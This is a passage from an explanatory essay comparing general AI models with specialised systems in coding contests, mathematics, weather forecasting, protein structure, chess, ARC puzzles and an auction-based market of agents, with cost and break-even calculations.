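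The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the hand-made procedure, because o3 also had more training and more recent data. Ratings on the contest website Codeforces separate the steps a little better. The original o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1,807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214, for a total gain of 541 points. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without the procedure, 510 points above the specialised system.

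OpenAI didn't train a special model for the 2025 olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that a group of OpenAI's general reasoning models finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. The best of them was the model that had just reached gold-medal level in mathematics.

Specialised methods still helped people working with weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, write large numbers of programs, group them by behaviour and rank the groups. This procedure, which is very similar to the one o3 had made unnecessary, was enough for a gold-medal score at the 2025 contest.

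*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports how much each kind of specialisation added to one system's score. On the 2025 problems, the model scored 130 points with a single attempt. Training on worked solutions raised this to 280, and practice with automatic scoring raised it to 291. Five rounds in which the system corrected its own programs then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438. More than half of the improvement therefore came from self-correction during the contest, which the system has to repeat for every new problem.

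By mid-2026 the best general models were well ahead of people at competitive programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, though one took it about three hours. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release to the public, and a small program that let the model use more computation.

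### From olympiad problems to open ones

DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language so that a computer could check every step, and some solutions took up to three days. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) describes the approach as a language model combined with elements of classic search.

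A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI reported the same score for a system that Scientific American described as a general-purpose reasoning model. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that OpenAI emphasised it hadn't built the model for the olympiad. Deep Think was more specialised, because DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general advice on approaching olympiad questions, though these additions are much smaller than a separate system for proofs.

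In 2026 general models moved on to problems that mathematicians hadn't solved. OpenAI announced solutions to ten of them, found by an early version of Astra, which it called "our next major model". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. That is about $200 per problem, excluding the cost of training, which the company can spread over Astra's other uses, and the time people spent preparing the manuscripts.

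In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* attributes them to an unreleased internal model and reports that most results took, on average, about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours. It doesn't identify the model, which could be an all-purpose successor to Astra or one with extra training in mathematics, so the October results are weaker evidence for generality than the ten from Astra.

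The figure of three hours per result also excludes failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If every problem took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per group, which is still very little for new mathematics.

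### Hurricanes, proteins and chess

General models don't lead in every field. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The models it outperforms are usually simulations of the atmosphere, which calculate each forecast from physical laws. A learned model is instead a network trained on decades of weather records. DeepMind's earlier system GenCast could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one specialised chip, while comparable simulations took hours on a supercomputer.

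The learned models depend on the simulations, because much of their training data comes from records that scientists made by fitting a simulation to past observations. A slower method had therefore already done part of the work needed to build them, as with the chess networks that learned from Stockfish's searches.

AlphaFold 2, another specialist, predicts protein structure. In a 2020 competition, its typical error was about 1 angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Both systems were specialised, so the gap shows the value of good design rather than of specialisation. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, and it was more accurate than many programs built for just one of these jobs. Breadth helped here because the tasks share the same chemistry. Folding laundry, the example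 Goldfeder and colleagues gave, has much less in common with predicting protein structure.

The gap between specialists and language models is widest in chess. At a tournament for language models in August 2025, o3 beat Grok 4 in the final by four games to none. Magnus Carlsen, who was commenting, rated o3 at roughly 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The best engines are rated above 3,500. Ratings of people and engines aren't strictly comparable, and language models have probably improved since, but an engine on an ordinary laptop examines millions of positions a second, far more than a model that reasons in words can consider.

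### Small models for routine work

A specialist may also be worth having if it is much cheaper than a general model, even if it is no better. Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA argued in 2025 that small language models should do most of the work in AI agents. Much of that work is repetitive, such as turning a request into a command with a fixed format. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. After examining three agents, they also estimated that small specialised models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that went to large ones, but they didn't test this by replacing the models.

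In 2024, Justin Zhao and colleagues adapted small models to each of 31 tasks, and the best ones scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4 on average. GPT-4 did better on six tasks, especially broad ones such as writing Python code. General models have improved a lot since then, so the small models' lead in accuracy may not have lasted, but their advantage in running costs is easier to maintain.

Whether that difference repays the work depends on the number of calls. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per call and a small one 0.1 cents, and that adapting the small one costs $2,700, mostly for collecting and checking examples. Each call saves 0.9 cents, so the specialist breaks even after

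2,700 / 0.009 = 300,000 calls.

Breaking even takes a month at 10,000 calls a day, but more than eight years at 100. If the price of the general model falls to 0.4 cents before then, each call saves only 0.3 cents, and breaking even takes 900,000 calls. A company that runs the small model on its own server also pays for the server while it sits idle. At 100 calls a day, the original saving is 90 cents a day, which wouldn't cover even a very cheap server.

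### Tiny networks and coloured grids

Very small networks have also done well on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that Chollet created to test how well a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that a network with only 7 million parameters had solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8% in the harder second version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model at the time, solved 37% and 5%. The small network drafts an answer and then improves it over repeated passes. It can only solve puzzles of this kind, and it has to train on the example pairs from the puzzles it will face.

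A general model soon overtook the small network. The table gives results from the organisation that runs the ARC competition. It tested the small network on puzzles that aren't public and got slightly lower scores.

| System | First version: solved, price per puzzle | Second version: solved, price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny network (2025) | 40%, $1.76 | 6.2%, $2.10 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 96%, $7.17 | 84.6%, $13.62 |

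A specialist that costs less per attempt can still cost more per correct answer if it usually fails. The tiny network costs less per attempt than Deep Think on both versions. Dividing that cost by the share of puzzles solved gives the cost of a correct answer, which is $4.40 for the tiny network and $7.47 for Deep Think on the first version, but about $34 and $16 on the second.

### A market for specialised agents

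The general models in these comparisons mostly worked alone, but a collection of specialists also needs a way to choose which one acts. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su et al., 2026) uses auctions to make this choice. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions. At every step, the agents that judge they can help place bids. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

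Suppose a searcher bids 2, a reader bids 5 and a writer bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The searcher pays 2 into a common fund and receives 5 from the reader, a profit of 3. The reader pays 5 and receives 8 from the writer, also a profit of 3. The writer pays 8 and receives 10, a profit of 2. If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 8. An agent therefore makes money if it leaves the task in a state that another agent will pay to take over, and nobody has to judge how much each agent contributed.

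All agents pay rent periodically, and those that run out of money disappear. A language model writes new agents by changing the instructions of successful ones or correcting those of failed ones. The first time a new agent can act, it bids slightly more than its rivals, so it gets at least one chance, and its bid stays fixed after that.

On 20 test questions about company accounts, a market of agents with one tool each got 60% right, while a single agent with all the tools got 45%, a difference of three questions. Over several measurements the market averaged 52.5%, only one or two questions better than the single agent. In mathematics, a market of agents limited to short answers scored 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without that limit. The market's average run scored 43.9%, which is worse than the single agent.

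Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over the market. They added an agent with all four financial research tools, which search company filings, search the web, read web pages and look up stored documents. Successful agents produce more variants of themselves, so generalists should have multiplied if broad access was an advantage. They multiplied briefly after about a dozen tasks, but soon only one was left. Meanwhile, the agents that searched filings and the agents that searched the web each grew to roughly five to eight.

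Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the instructions changed. The filing specialist learned to avoid a few recurring mistakes, such as using a figure from the wrong financial year or for one division instead of the whole company. The generalist needed rules for everything, so its instructions grew into a long list of sensible precautions, such as checking sources against each other. These precautions made the generalist more careful, but didn't make it the best choice at any particular step.

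The explanation is plausible, but the experiment only counted agents and didn't test whether longer instructions caused the generalist's decline. The format may also have put the generalist at a disadvantage, because an agent could make only one tool call per turn, so having four tools didn't let it do more at once. The last generalist survived to the end, so the small population doesn't mean the agent was useless.

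All of these agents ran on the same unchanged language model. The filing specialist had its own instructions and tool, but its ability to read English, understand accounts and write a query came from the general model. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a model trained for finance would beat a general one. It suggests instead that a general model works better with a short set of instructions for the job at hand than with instructions for every job, which fits the earlier tests in which agents did worse with long, exhaustive skills. A language model also wrote the new instructions based on what had worked, so the market is a small example of a general system making its own specialists.

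Another of the experiments complicates the lesson that specialists win. On open-ended scientific questions, the market started with separate agents for background reading, planning, working out the answer and checking it. An early question about superconducting circuits took ten steps, with the checker reviewing each piece of work. Over time, the agent that worked out the answers acquired instructions to check its own equations, test special cases and substitute the result back in. This agent, one of the most successful, had become more general by taking on the checker's job. A later question about purifying proteins took three steps and no separate checker, though another later question still took ten.

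The accuracy figures also leave out the extra model calls that the auctions require. The scientific market had 14 live agents for the protein question, and each had to call the model at every step to decide whether to take part. Three steps could therefore take 42 calls for these decisions, plus three to carry out the steps. A single agent would have needed only three calls in total.

Qi and colleagues compared general models with a specialist on one task, designing how a chip should schedule the calculations of an image-recognition network. They scored each design by multiplying the energy it used by the time it took, so lower is better. DOSA, an optimisation program built for this job, averaged 80.2, a single general agent averaged 43.1, and the market averaged 39.3. Most of the improvement over DOSA came from using a general model, and the market added a little more.

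### What decides the winner?

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of data they involve, how quickly someone needs an answer, how serious an error is and how often the task comes up.

| Task | More accurate | Data | Time for an answer | Harm from an error | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming and mathematics | General model | Text and code | Minutes to hours | Low | Few |
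| Questions about financial reports | General model | Text | Minutes | Medium | Many |
| Finding names in agreements (2023) | Specialist | Labelled text | Seconds | Medium | Very many |
| Forecasting hurricanes | Specialist | Weather records | Minutes to hours | Very high | Several a day |
| Predicting protein structures | Specialist | Protein sequences and structures | Minutes to hours | Medium | Millions |
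| Choosing chess moves | Specialist | Chess positions | Seconds | Low | Billions |

The kind of data best separates the tasks where general models win from those where specialists do. General models have overtaken specialists at tasks that people can state and solve in words, symbols or code, where practice on one kind of problem can help with others. Specialists lead where the important regularities are in weather maps, protein sequences or chess positions, which make up little of a language model's training data. This fits Baxter's bound, because learning tasks together helps little when they share little structure. The exception is finding names in agreements, a text task won by a specialist that had learned from many labelled examples of exactly what the test required, while GPT-4 had only 20.

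Speed matters mainly when a task needs a huge number of small decisions, as in chess. For a single hard problem, waiting a few hours for a general model is usually acceptable.

The stakes of a task are a poor guide to whether a specialised system will beat a general one, although Hasan and colleagues expect high-stakes work in a particular field to favour specialised systems. Specialists lead at both hurricane forecasting and chess, where errors do very different amounts of harm. High stakes are a good reason to test a system thoroughly, and a narrow task may be easier to test, but high stakes don't make a specialist more accurate.

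Which system is worth paying for often depends on how many times it will be used, though this has little to do with which is more accurate. A company that makes ten million similar calls a month may prefer a small specialised model even if a general model is slightly better, while one that needs a few hard answers should probably pay for the general model.

How long a specialist keeps its lead also matters, because a better general model can make it obsolete even if the task never changes. BloombergGPT and o1-ioi each lost their lead within months because both were language models doing tasks that general language models were also getting better at. Someone who adapts a language model for a text task can therefore expect to have only until the next release or two to recover the cost. A hurricane model is a safer investment, since a better chatbot doesn't by itself produce a better forecast.
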